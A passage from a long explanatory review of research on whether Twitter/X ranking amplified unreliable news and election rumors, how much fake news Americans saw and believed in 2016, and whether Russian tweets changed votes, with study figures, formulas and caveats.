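Counting links misses false claims made in plain text or a picture. Duskin and colleagues therefore also looked for tweets about 135 rumors that circulated during the midterms, such as the claim that marking a ballot with a Sharpie pen would invalidate it. For the right-leaning accounts, at least one such tweet appeared in 34 of 240 visits to the chronological feed (14%) and 68 of 240 visits to the ranked feed (28%). For the left-leaning and mixed accounts, the difference between feeds was not significant.

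For the same right-leaning accounts, ranking reduced links to unreliable sites but doubled the frequency of visits that included an election rumor. A study that counted only links would have recorded an improvement. The rumor count may have included tweets that mocked a rumor, such as the Sharpie claim, because the researchers labeled tweets by the rumor they concerned and not by whether each tweet was false.

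Who an account followed mattered more for its exposure to rumors than which feed it used. Even in the chronological feed, right-leaning accounts encountered rumors nearly six times as often as left-leaning ones.

### More views for the same engagement

In January 2023, Twitter began to let researchers see how many times people had viewed each tweet. Corsi (2024), in *Evaluating Twitter's algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content*, used these counts to study about 2.7 million English-language tweets on COVID-19 and climate change from the second half of that month. Corsi scored the linked sites from zero to one on a scale that combines several rating services. The sample included 87,769 tweets linking to low-credibility sites, which scored 0.4 or below, and 187,643 linking to high-credibility sites, which scored 0.6 or above.

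Tweets with many reactions, or from authors with many followers, get more views. To allow for this, Corsi divided the tweets into four groups by engagement and four by followers, and compared low- and high-credibility tweets within each of the 16 combinations. Over 1,000 random resamples, low-credibility tweets about COVID-19 averaged 19% more views than high-credibility ones, and low-credibility tweets about climate change averaged 96% more.

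Most of the difference came from tweets in the top group for both engagement and followers. In that group, low-credibility tweets about COVID-19 averaged about 3,100 extra views, and those about climate change about 9,200. The most-viewed example cited a *Daily Mail* article about an army unit that had monitored British critics of lockdown. The tweet counted as low-credibility because of the newspaper's score, regardless of the article's accuracy.

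The advantage was 10 to 15 percentage points larger for tweets with abusive or insulting language. It was also larger for right-leaning sites than for left-leaning ones, by 6 points on COVID-19 and 18 points on climate change. The largest increase, about 140 to 155 points, was among accounts with the old check mark that Twitter gave to public figures.

Corsi interprets the extra views as amplification, but they could also mean that people who saw the tweets were less likely to react to them. Suppose two tweets from similar accounts each get 100 reactions, but the one linking to *The Guardian* has 5,000 views and the one linking to Gateway Pundit has 6,000. The software may have promoted the second tweet more, or it may have treated both alike and the Gateway Pundit link drew fewer reactions per view. Corsi acknowledges that engagement, followers and views all affect one another.

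The groups are also broad. An author with 50,000 followers and one with five million could both fall into the top quarter, so differences in audience size within that group could explain some of its gap.

Li and Gao report the opposite pattern in 18,884 tweets about the 2024 election, where those linking to low-credibility sites averaged about a third as many views as those linking to mainstream news. Most of this conflict comes from the difference in measures, since Li and Gao did not match these tweets on followers or engagement, and mainstream outlets usually have much larger audiences. The topic and the year also differed. Neither comparison included a chronological feed, so neither shows how many views the same tweets would have had without ranking.

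### Angrier posts

Two studies from early 2023 compared what real people saw with what the accounts they followed had posted. Neither measured the reliability of news sources, but both are relevant to one suspected reason that ranking might favour false stories, which is that software trained on users' reactions favours tweets that provoke reactions.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed, and the researchers built a chronological feed from the ten newest tweets by accounts the participant followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations,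 a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.47 higher in the ranked feed | 0.75 higher |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.27 higher | 0.37 higher |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | 0.06 higher | 0.18 lower |

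Tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the party the reader opposed (both by 0.24), and they left readers feeling slightly worse about that party. So the software chose angrier political tweets than readers would have seen from the accounts they followed, and readers wanted those tweets less than the ones it left out.

To test a remedy, Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The re-ranked tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because tweets from the opposing political side had been removed. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only the top of the feed on the days they took part.

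*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* reports something similar for French volunteers, whose browsers recorded the tweets on their screens. Bouchaud and colleagues compared the share of some kind of tweet on a person's screen with its share of everything that the person's followed accounts had posted:

amplification = (share of tweets shown / share of tweets posted − 1) × 100%

About 2.2% of the tweets posted by followed accounts were toxic, meaning they contained insults, threats or obscenities. In January and early February 2023, the software amplified toxic tweets by 49%, so they made up about 3.3% of what the volunteers saw from those accounts. Across Twitter, toxic tweets drew more than twice as many replies and likes per view as other tweets, which probably explains why the software favored them.

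The pattern persisted after Twitter became X. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. An AI model controlled each account, reading posts and deciding whether to like them or follow their authors as a person with a given age, background and politics might. The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological one. It did not significantly increase left-leaning posts, and it reduced them for right-leaning users.

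Angry tweets are not necessarily false, since many accurate reports make people angry. But if the stories on unreliable sites are angrier than average, ranking that favours angry tweets would help those stories even though the software does not measure accuracy. Corsi's result for abusive tweets is consistent with that.

### News organizations lost reach

The reliability of what people saw also depends on which accounts ranking favoured. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected, matching 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. *The New York Times* appeared in the chronological feeds of 56 of these 376 people but in the ranked feeds of only 23. The Associated Press fell from 52 to 12 and CNN from 46 to 23, while Musk's account rose from 94 to 179. Most of the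 other large gains went to entertainment accounts and commentators, many of them on the right.

The researchers then looked for traits that predicted whether an account gained or lost reach. Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted since buying Twitter gained the most, and accounts that posted more agitating tweets also gained. Accounts that posted more links lost reach. After the researchers controlled for these traits, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still did worse.

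The link with Musk may not be causal. He could have come across these accounts because the software was already promoting them. The traits also explained only about a quarter of the variation between accounts.

Efstratiou and colleagues found that businesses and government bodies with official check marks lost reach. This finding and Corsi's result for accounts with the old mark could both be right, because Corsi compared low- and high-credibility tweets from such accounts, while Efstratiou and colleagues compared ranked feeds with chronological ones. If ranking reduced the reach of the Associated Press by three quarters and that of a less reliable verified outlet by only a quarter, for example, both outlets would lose reach, but the less reliable one would gain relative to the Associated Press.

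### When likes make up for missing replies

Li and Gao argue that the fault lies in how X combines its predictions. Because the score is a weighted sum, a tweet that few people are likely to reply to can still score well if enough people are likely to like or retweet it. They call this "engagement fungibility". Under the 2023 weights, a rise of 27 percentage points in the predicted chance of a like offsets a fall of one point in the predicted chance of a reply.

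They classify replies and quotes as thoughtful reactions, and likes and retweets as quick ones, which take one click and often no reading. Replies make up a smaller share of the reactions to low-credibility tweets (33.0% against 46.4%), so a formula in which likes can substitute for replies would give those tweets more exposure than one that requires some replies.

Their remedy is a gate that reduces a tweet's score if the software expects few thoughtful reactions. If S is the ordinary score, T the part of it that comes from replies and quotes, θ the threshold and c a number that sets how sharply the gate closes, the new score is:

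S × 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − θ)/c))

In the earlier example, the false ballot story scored higher than the friend's question about a polling place, 0.180 to 0.155, under the reply weight of 5.0 that X adopted in August 2026. Replies contributed 0.050 to the false story's score and 0.125 to the friend's, so with a threshold of 0.1 and c set at 0.025, the gate multiplies the false story's score by 0.12 and the friend's by 0.73. The friend's question then ranks higher, 0.113 to 0.021.

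Li and Gao could not try this on X, so they built a simulation from 40 million tweets about the 2024 election. It works in four steps:

1. A model trained on those tweets predicts how likely people are to reply to, retweet, like or quote a tweet. It uses 18 facts about the tweet, its author and the time of day.
2. A scoring rule combines the four predictions.
3. The simulation gives the tweet an audience in proportion to its score.
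4. It then draws random numbers of reactions, based on the size of the audience and the predictions.

Researchers ran 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility tweets through five scoring rules, 100 times each. The gate reduced the exposure of low-credibility tweets relative to high-credibility ones, as did two other rules that required thoughtful reactions. Of 2,083 combinations of weights tested in the ordinary formula, 74% increased the relative exposure of low-credibility tweets, and X's August 2026 weights made no significant difference.

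The gate had a modest effect, however, cutting low-credibility tweets' share of total exposure by 3–8%, depending on the threshold. It did not change the top tenth of tweets, so someone who reads only the top of a feed might notice little difference.

### What the simulation can show

A simulation can change one part of the software and hold everything else fixed, which no outside audit of X can do. It is good evidence that the form of the scoring rule can matter more than its weights. But its results depend on its assumptions. The real system uses thousands of signals about each viewer, and real users and publishers would adapt. For example, if only tweets with many expected replies did well, publishers might write tweets to start arguments.

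Replies are also a doubtful sign of thought, since a reply may be just an insult. The French audit found that toxic tweets attract extra replies as well as extra likes. Li and Gao repeated the simulation with three other ways of dividing the reactions and got the same result, but every version used the same data and source labels.

They also checked whether the gate would catch false claims, not just unreliable sites, and it did not. An AI model judged the claims in 400 tweets, and the gate demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others. The same happened with 851 tweets to which X users had attached a Community Note, usually a correction.

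A larger limitation is that the simulation never compares ranking with a chronological feed. Even under the ordinary formula, low-credibility tweets got only about a third as much simulated exposure as high-credibility ones, similar to the ratio on X. The simulation therefore supports the claim that X could give unreliable sites less exposure than it does, but it cannot show that ranking gives them more than they would get without it.

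Reading X's code does not settle whether ranking favours unreliable sources either. Bekavac and Mayer point out that since 2025, X's language model, Grok, has helped moderate, annotate and rank posts. Outsiders can see where the software attaches Grok's annotations to a post, but not how Grok produces them.

### Applying the later audits to 2016

Some of what these audits measured could not have happened in 2016, when nearly all the tweets Twitter's software ranked came from accounts the user followed. The software could move a Gateway Pundit link up or down, but it could rarely show the site to someone whose followed accounts never shared it. In 2023, about 37% of the tweets in the French volunteers' ranked feeds came from accounts they did not follow. *Auditing political exposure bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2025) ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 campaign and found a share of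 about half.

Musk's influence is another difference from 2016. The test accounts in the midterm audit began collecting tweets only five days after he took over, and Corsi, Milli and the French researchers all worked in early 2023. The gains by accounts he replied to are therefore not evidence about 2016. Among the comparisons of feeds, the early 2020 audit by Bandy and Diakopoulos predates his takeover, but it used only eight test accounts.

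The size of any effect depends mostly on how much of the feed was ranked. In 2016 the software picked about a dozen tweets per visit, and only when the user had been away for a while. Suppose a right-leaning user read 12 ranked tweets and 38 chronological ones, and links to unreliable sites appeared in 0.7% of the ranked tweets and 5.8% of the chronological ones, as they did for right-leaning test accounts in 2022. The user would see about 2.3 such links per visit instead of the 2.9 in a fully chronological feed, a drop of about a fifth. A fully ranked feed would have cut them by about nine tenths. If the 2016 software had instead doubled the number of unreliable links among its picks, the total would have risen by about a quarter. Either effect would have been much smaller for heavy users, whose feeds were mostly chronological. Retweets could have magnified either effect, since a modest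 change in how often people pass a story on can greatly change how widely it spreads.

The direction of the effect in 2016 is harder to infer. The software predicted reactions in 2016, as it did later, and Twitter disclosed no signal for accuracy. If angry tweets drew extra reactions in 2016 too, ranking probably favored them. Some of the publishers were also the same. Gateway Pundit, the most-tweeted fake news site of the 2016 campaign, was among the most common low-credibility sites in Corsi's data for both topics. But the later feeds contained few links. If the 2016 software also tended to pass over tweets with links, which nobody outside the company knows, ranking may have reduced exposure to such sites.

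The finding most likely to hold in other years is that ranking works against accounts that post constantly. In the French audit, accounts that averaged more than ten tweets a day got 22% less space in the ranked feed than expected from how much they posted, while accounts that rarely posted got more than twice as much as expected. Bandy and Diakopoulos had found the same tendency in 2020 with different methods, so ranking probably worked against most supersharers in 2016 too, though perhaps less strongly.

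## What Americans saw, remembered and believed

Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter in 2016, so Twitter data cannot show how much fake news the whole public encountered. Surveys and web browsing records suggest that the average adult read and remembered one to three false stories during the campaign. People reached fake news sites far more often through Facebook than through Twitter, and a conservative minority made most of the visits.

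### Thirty headlines, six of them invented

In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) surveyed 1,208 adults online in the week of 28 November 2016. Each person saw 15 headlines drawn at random from a list of 30. They said whether they recalled seeing each one reported or discussed before the election, and whether they would have guessed at the time that it was true. The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population on ten characteristics, including age, education, party and news habits.

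Fourteen of the headlines were false stories that had circulated during the campaign, such as one claiming that the Pope had endorsed Trump, and ten were true. Allcott and Gentzkow invented the other six to measure false memory, because a plausible headline can seem familiar to someone who has never seen it. They wrote three stories, each in two versions, one that hurt Clinton and one that hurt Trump. In one story, a campaign planned to offer the other side's voters a ride to the polls and then take them to the wrong place.

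About 15.3% of people recalled seeing the average false headline that had circulated, and 14.1% recalled the average one invented for the survey. The 1.2-point difference is an estimate of the share who had really seen and remembered a false story. It could be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval extends up to 2.9 points.

This correction works only if the invented headlines were as plausible as the ones that actually circulated, so Allcott and Gentzkow used a pilot survey to choose the invented ones. If people found the invented headlines more plausible, the correction subtracts too much. The method also misses any story that people saw but had forgotten by the end of November.

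### About one false story per adult

To estimate total exposure, Allcott and Gentzkow compiled 156 false election stories from Snopes, PolitiFact and BuzzFeed News. Facebook users had shared the 115 pro-Trump stories 30.3 million times and the 41 pro-Clinton stories 7.6 million times. The false headlines in the survey averaged 386,000 shares each, and 1.2% of adults had seen and remembered each one. That is about 0.03 remembered stories per adult for every million shares, or 1.14 stories per adult for all 38 million shares.

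The estimate is imprecise. If the true difference in recall were 2.9 points instead of 1.2, the average would be nearly three stories, and the data are also consistent with an average of zero. Two rougher methods gave similar answers. If every Facebook share led to 20 page visits, a higher ratio than any the study found in published sources, adults would have made an average of about three visits each. Web traffic data showed 159 million visits to 65 fake news sites in the month around the election, or 0.64 per adult, and only about 55% of the articles on those sites were false.

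Grinberg and colleagues estimate that Twitter users saw about ten fake news links on average in the last month of the campaign. This figure is higher partly because it counts links that people scrolled past. It also covers only Twitter users and counts every article from a listed site, true or false.

### Belief followed politics

Just over half of the people who recalled a false headline said they had believed it, compared with less than a tenth of those who did not recall it. The pattern was the same for the invented headlines, which nobody had seen, so it does not show that seeing fake news made people believe it. People who found a headline plausible were more likely both to believe it and to think they remembered it.

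The table shows the share of each group that believed the average headline, from the January 2017 draft by Allcott and Gentzkow.

| Group | Pro-Trump, circulated | Pro-Trump, invented | Pro-Clinton, circulated | Pro-Clinton, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 25% | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| Independents | 11% | 17% | 17% | 13% |
| Democrats | 6% | 4% | 25% | 21% |

Two economists made up some pro-Trump headlines, and Republicans believed them at least as often as the ones that had spread on Facebook. That suggests people's politics mattered more than whether they had seen a story. Across all headlines, true and false, Democrats were 17 percentage points more likely to believe those that favored their side and Republicans 15 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some people may have answered to support their party rather than say what they believed, which would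 exaggerate both figures.

People whose social media friends mostly backed the same candidate showed more of this bias, while voters who decided late showed less. Older people were better at recognizing false headlines, although older Twitter users had more fake news in their feeds. Both findings can be true, because people don't necessarily believe the links in their feeds, and older people who take online surveys may not be typical of their age group.

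### One false story and 36 television advertisements

In the January 2017 draft, Allcott and Gentzkow calculated how many people each false story would have had to win over to decide the election. Trump would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if his margin over Clinton had been smaller in every state by 0.51% of the voting-age population.

They gave every false story a fixed chance, f, of persuading someone who remembered it to vote for the candidate it favored. The chance needed to change the result is:

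f = m / [e × (n + 2c + m)]

- m is the margin to explain, 0.0051.
- e is the average number of pro-Trump stories each adult remembered, minus the pro-Clinton ones: 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69.
- n is the share of adults who did not vote or chose a minor candidate, 0.480.
- c is the share who voted for Clinton, 0.266. It counts twice because each Clinton voter who switches takes a vote from her and gives one to Trump.

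The result is 0.0073, so each story would have had to persuade about one in 137 of the people who remembered it and were not already voting for Trump. Allcott and Gentzkow compared this with research by Spenkuch and Toniatti on the 2004 and 2008 elections, which found that ten extra television advertisements per adult moved the margin by 0.175 percentage points. They rounded this to a persuasion rate of 0.0002 per advertisement, so one false story would have had to be as persuasive as 36 advertisements, or closer to 40 without the rounding.

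The model assumes that every story was equally persuasive, that the effects of several stories add up, and that fake news shifted votes by the same amount in every state. It could therefore miss an effect concentrated in Wisconsin. It also assumes that people could be persuaded by stories they didn't believe. Allcott and Gentzkow tried several other assumptions about exposure:

| Assumption | Extra pro-Trump stories per adult | Advertisements needed |
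|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.69 | 36 |
| People remembered only half the stories they saw | 1.37 | 18 |
| Each Facebook share led to 20 people seeing the story | 1.85 | 13 |
| Only stories that people believed count (upper limit) | 0.53 | 47 |
| Clinton voters saw fewer pro-Trump stories and more pro-Clinton ones | 0.1 for Clinton voters, 0.69 for non-voters | 66 |

The choice of advertising study matters more than any of these. Gordon and Hartmann's results imply that advertisements are about ten times as persuasive as Spenkuch and Toniatti found, which would cut the 36 to about four. An experiment by Gerber and colleagues in a Texas governor's race implies that a single advertisement would be enough. Allcott and Gentzkow preferred Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate, partly because the Texas experiment measured what people told a survey within a week of seeing the advertisements rather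 than how they voted. The figure of one in 137 does not depend on which advertising study is right.

By April 2017, Allcott and Gentzkow had dropped the 36-advertisement calculation from the paper's abstract, and the published article does not include it. They write only that if a false story was about as persuasive as one campaign advertisement, the stories in their database would have changed vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point. They add that a false story could be more persuasive, since a papal endorsement would surprise voters more than a typical advertisement. They did not take a position on whether fake news decided the election.

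### Who visited the sites

Web browsing records don't depend on memory. *Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2018) combined survey answers from 2,525 Americans with records of the pages they visited on their computers from 7 October to 14 November 2016. The final version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020, has substantially different figures.

| Measure | 2018 draft | 2020 article |
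|---|---|---|
| Americans who visited at least one of the sites | 27.4% | 44.3% |
| Average share of people's online news reading | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Trump supporters who visited | 40% (pro-Trump sites only) | 57% |
| Clinton supporters who visited | 15% (pro-Trump sites only) | 28% |
| Concentration of visits | 59% by the most conservative 10% | 62% by the most conservative 20% |

The change comes mainly from the list of sites. The draft counted sites that had published at least two of the false stories in Allcott and Gentzkow's database, and left out longer-established ones. The article used the 490 sites that Grinberg and colleagues had labeled, and called them "untrustworthy" instead of "fake news". As with the counts of links on Twitter, the level depends heavily on the list, but with both lists the visits lean to the right and are concentrated among a small group of people. They are less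 concentrated in the article, since the draft had attributed almost the same share of visits to half as many people.

The researchers scored how conservative people's reading was by the political slant of all the news sites they visited. In the draft, the tenth with the most conservative reading averaged 33 articles on pro-Trump fake news sites in just over five weeks, while no other tenth averaged more than about four. These readers still read mainstream news, and the people who read the most of it also visited fake news sites the most, a pattern that also appeared on Twitter. Fact-checks almost never reached people who had read the stories they corrected.

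The records cover only pages that people opened on a computer. They leave out phone browsing and false headlines that people read on Facebook or Twitter without opening the story, so the true share of people who came across a false story was probably higher than 44%.

### Facebook and Twitter as routes to fake news

Guess and colleagues could not see which link a person had clicked, so they looked at the last three pages each person had opened in the 30 seconds before visiting an article. The 2018 draft compares fake news articles with hard news (national news, politics and world affairs).

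| Site visited just before | Before fake news articles | Before hard news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Webmail, such as Gmail | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Google | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Twitter | 0.9% | 1.9% |

People visited fake news sites after using Facebook about 25 times as often as after using Twitter, although Facebook had only about three times as many American users. Facebook use also preceded fake news much more often than hard news, while Twitter use preceded hard news more often. At least two thirds of the fake news visits followed none of the four, so many readers probably went straight to a site or followed a link from another one.

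The University of Exeter's *Facebook “prominent gateway” to untrustworthy websites during 2016 US presidential election* confirms that, in the published version of the study, Facebook also came ahead of Twitter, Google and webmail as a gateway to these sites. Similarly, Allcott and Gentzkow recorded only Facebook shares of the false stories because there were vastly more of them than shares on other social media.

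Twitter was therefore a minor direct route to fake news sites for the American public, but false stories on Twitter may still have reached many people. Browsing records omit claims that people saw in the tweet itself, such as Tyler's voting machine video, and claims that journalists and politicians picked up on Twitter and repeated elsewhere.

### Fewer visits in 2020

Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023) repeated the browsing study for the 2020 election, using a list of untrustworthy sites more than three times as long. Even so, the share of Americans who visited one fell from 44.3% to 26.2%, according to Stanford University's *The 2020 election saw fewer people clicking on misinformation websites*. Older people and conservatives were still the most likely to visit, though less so than in 2016.

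Facebook's share of the visits fell from 15.1% to 5.6%, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Misinformation fails to sway voters in 2020 election, study finds*. Moore suggests in the article that the company's efforts against misinformation may explain the drop. On Twitter, by contrast, the share of posted political links that went to fake news sources barely changed between the 2016 and 2020 voter panels.

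The researchers warned that people might have moved to other platforms or to private messaging services such as WhatsApp, where their activity would not appear in browsing records. The 26.2% still amounted to nearly 68 million people, who made an estimated 1.5 billion visits, or about 22 each.

### A tenth of a percent of media use

*Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) compared fake news with everything else Americans watched and read. It combined nationally representative data on television, computer and phone use. News of any kind made up at most 14.2% of daily media use, and Americans got about five times as much of it from television as online. Fake news sites accounted for about 0.1% of all media use, or roughly 1% of news.

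The figure is small partly because the comparison includes entertainment. Someone who spends eight hours a day on media and 30 seconds on a fake news site is about average, and 30 seconds could be enough to read one alarming headline. Time spent is a reasonable measure of how large a part fake news plays in people's lives, but a poor one of how much any single story matters. The television figures also count a news broadcast as ordinary news even if a politician makes a false claim on it.

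### The argument that the harm is misunderstood

In their *Nature* review, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that exposure to misinformation is low on average and concentrated in a small group who already hold extreme views and seek it out. They argue that journalists and public intellectuals are wrong to say that most people see a lot of misinformation, that algorithms are the main reason they see it, or that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarization.

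Budak and colleagues attribute much of the misunderstanding to counts reported without totals. Reports that Russian posts reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook rarely mentioned an estimate that those posts were 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Counts of shares and likes also mislead, because people share different things from what they read. In one study they cite, fake news sites received 7.0% of the clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data. BuzzFeed News's list of the most successful false stories has the same weakness.

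Their evidence that audiences seek out false news comes mostly from YouTube, where people often reached extremist videos through links on other sites or channel subscriptions. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels. Web search shows a similar pattern. In *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, people who searched for an unreliable site visited one about nine times in ten, compared with less than one in 200 for other searches.

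Several of the reviewers co-wrote some of the studies they relied on. Nyhan worked on the 2016 browsing study, and Rothschild and Watts worked with Allen. The reviewers also make a small mistake about Twitter. They say that 6.7% of the political links people saw in 2016 came from untrustworthy sources, but that is the share among links that Grinberg and colleagues' panel posted. The share in the panel's feeds was 5.0%, which fits the reviewers' argument slightly better.

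### Replies to the argument

The debate continues. According to Scientific American, another commentary in *Nature* argued that misinformation is a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Berger (2024) noted in a critical response that Budak and colleagues refute "three very specific claims". Evidence that the average person sees little fake news doesn't show how it affects the people who see a lot. Budak and colleagues agree, and recommend that platforms measure exposure among extremist groups, where they think violence and other harms are most likely.

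A stronger reply is that nearly all the low figures count visits or links to listed websites. Like the counts of links on Twitter, they include accurate articles on those sites and miss false claims made elsewhere. Nobody has measured whether the two errors cancel out.

False claims also spread beyond the fringe through politicians and the press, as Tyler's video did when it reached *The Washington Post*'s live blog. Budak and colleagues accept that traditional media and political leaders expose far more people to false claims than websites do. This supports their view that social media gets too much of the blame, but it also means that the figure of 0.1% of media use does not measure how many people heard a false story.

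The claim about algorithms is the least certain for Twitter in 2016. The evidence that Budak and colleagues cite comes mainly from YouTube and from experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 campaign. They acknowledge that demand and ranking are hard to separate, because recommendations respond to users' earlier choices. The same was true of Twitter in 2016, and separating the two would require data that only the company has. *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024) warns that platforms are giving researchers less access.

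## Whether exposure changed votes in 2016

The best evidence on whether Twitter exposure changed votes in 2016 concerns Russian accounts. A study that followed the same people through the campaign found that exposure to these accounts had no meaningful effect on their votes. Other researchers have inferred that Russian tweets, bots or false stories did change votes, but most of their evidence is correlational, and in several cases the causation could run the other way.

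### Following the same people

Most researchers who measured exposure on Twitter had no record of how the exposed people voted. Grinberg and colleagues, for example, had their panel's feeds but did not interview the panel. Eady and colleagues had data on both exposure and voting. The polling firm YouGov interviewed their 1,496 respondents in three waves, from April 2016 to the end of October, and asked them after the election whether they had voted and for whom. The researchers collected the 1.2 billion tweets posted in the eight months before the election by accounts the respondents followed, and identified those from accounts that Twitter had traced to the Internet Research Agency.

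The researchers interviewed the same people repeatedly, so they could compare each person's views over time. If a lifelong conservative wanted a border wall in both April and October, that opinion could not count as an effect of Russian tweets, however many were in the person's feed. A single survey in October would have shown only that people with many Russian tweets in their feeds tended to want a wall.

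The method removes the influence of anything fixed about a person, such as upbringing or religion, but not of things that changed during the campaign. If someone lost a job in August, turned toward Trump and began following more of his supporters, the job loss would have caused both the exposure and the change of opinion.

### The people with most exposure were strong Republicans

A campaign usually tries to persuade undecided voters, get its own supporters to vote or discourage the other side's from voting. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. The pattern held after Eady and colleagues controlled for respondents' other characteristics and social media use.

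The researchers also looked for a second group of heavily exposed people among strong Democrats. Investigators believe the agency wanted disappointed supporters of Bernie Sanders, Clinton's rival for the Democratic nomination, to stay at home or vote for a minor party. But exposure rose steadily from the most Democratic respondents to the most Republican, so the tweets mostly missed that audience.

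Exposure to tweets from Russian accounts was also very concentrated. The top 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of it, and the top 10% for 98%. For tweets from American news media, the top 1% accounted for 24%. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures to the Russian accounts came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that respondents followed, so few people had chosen to follow a Russian account.

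### Opinions on the issues

Respondents used a scale from 0 to 100 to give their positions on eight issues, including the border wall, tariffs on China and Trump's proposed ban on Muslims entering the country. They also placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative and said where they thought each candidate stood. Eady and colleagues measured perceived polarization as the distance between the two candidates' placements.

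The researchers measured exposure in two ways. They recorded whether a person had any Russian tweets in their feed, and they took the logarithm of one plus the number of those tweets. On the logarithmic scale, going from 0 tweets to 9 counts as much as going from 9 to 99. This reduces the influence of the few most exposed people, although the researchers acknowledge that heavily exposed people still drive the estimates.

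Of the 36 relationships they tested, two were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. Neither pointed toward greater polarization.

### What the data can rule out

Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. A survey of 20 people, for example, would rarely find a significant effect of anything. Eady and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The test makes this check separately for each direction.

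For the issues and the liberal-to-conservative scale, the threshold was 0.2 standard deviations. If answers about the border wall had a standard deviation of 30 points, that would be six points on the 100-point scale. The data ruled out an effect that large for 17 of the 18 outcomes. The estimated effects averaged 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations.

The researchers scored each respondent on how their choice changed between April and the election. Someone who ranked Clinton above Trump in April and then voted for Trump scored +1, someone who moved from Trump to Clinton scored −1, and someone who did not change scored 0. The researchers then predicted the average score given respondents' actual exposure to Russian tweets, and again as if nobody had seen any.

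The difference was −0.18 percentage points, a tiny shift away from Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Among 1,000 such Twitter users, the best estimate is that about two fewer people moved to Trump because of the tweets, but the data are compatible with anything from about 12 fewer to about eight more.

The negative sign may come partly from the scoring. Strong Republicans had most of the exposure, and most of them presumably preferred Trump from the start. Anyone who already preferred him could score 0 or −1 but not +1, because they could not move toward him. The score would also not count a Trump supporter whom the tweets persuaded to vote instead of staying home. A broader measure partly covers that possibility by counting abstention or a minor-party vote as leaving one's candidate. Its estimate was −0.4 points.

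### Could the upper bound have decided Wisconsin?

Eady and colleagues compare their result with Trump's margin of 0.77 percentage points in Wisconsin. They write that the predicted gain for Trump was below 0.7 points in 95% of their simulations, which does not quite match an interval that ends at 0.78. But the 0.78 is not directly comparable with Trump's margin, because it is a share of Twitter users who changed sides, while the margin is a gap between two candidates among all voters.

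Putting them on the same scale requires adjusting for two facts. Only 21% of adults used Twitter, and a voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, because Clinton loses one and Trump gains one.

| Step | Best estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users who moved to Trump because of the tweets, net | −0.18% | 0.78% |
| As a share of all adults (× 0.21) | −0.04% | 0.16% |
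| Change in Trump's margin (× 2) | −0.08 points | 0.33 points |
| Trump's margin in Wisconsin | 0.77 points | 0.77 points |

Even at the upper bound, the Russian tweets would account for less than half of Trump's lead in Wisconsin. The calculation assumes that Twitter users made up the same share of the population there as nationally, had the same exposure to the tweets, and were as likely to vote as other adults. It also assumes that the tweets affected only people on Twitter. Twitter users may have voted at a higher rate, but they would have had to make up about half of the state's voters for the upper bound to reach Trump's lead of 0.77 points.

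The largest uncertainty is whether Wisconsin was typical. The study's national sample of 1,496 people probably included fewer than 30 from the state, so it could not detect an effect concentrated there.

Trump's closest win was in Michigan, by about 0.2 points, followed by Pennsylvania, by about 0.7, although Eady and colleagues say it was Wisconsin. Wisconsin is still the right state to compare, because Clinton needed all three to win the presidency. The upper bound of 0.33 points is large enough to explain Trump's win in Michigan, but losing Michigan alone would not have cost him the election.

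### What the study does not cover

The researchers stress that their data are observational, so they cannot be confident that any relationship, or the lack of one, shows whether exposure had an effect. Randomly assigning voters to see Russian propaganda during a campaign would have been unethical. The interval of −1.15 to 0.78 accounts for chance but not for unmeasured differences between people with more and less exposure.

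The study measured potential exposure, which tends to make any real effect harder to detect because a person who saw none of the Russian tweets in their feed counts the same as one who read them all. The results apply only to Twitter and only to the Russian accounts that the company identified.

The study also does not cover false news in general, because most of the agency's tweets were not obviously false. No known study has used the same design, which combines Twitter feeds with repeated interviews, to examine fake news sites in 2016.

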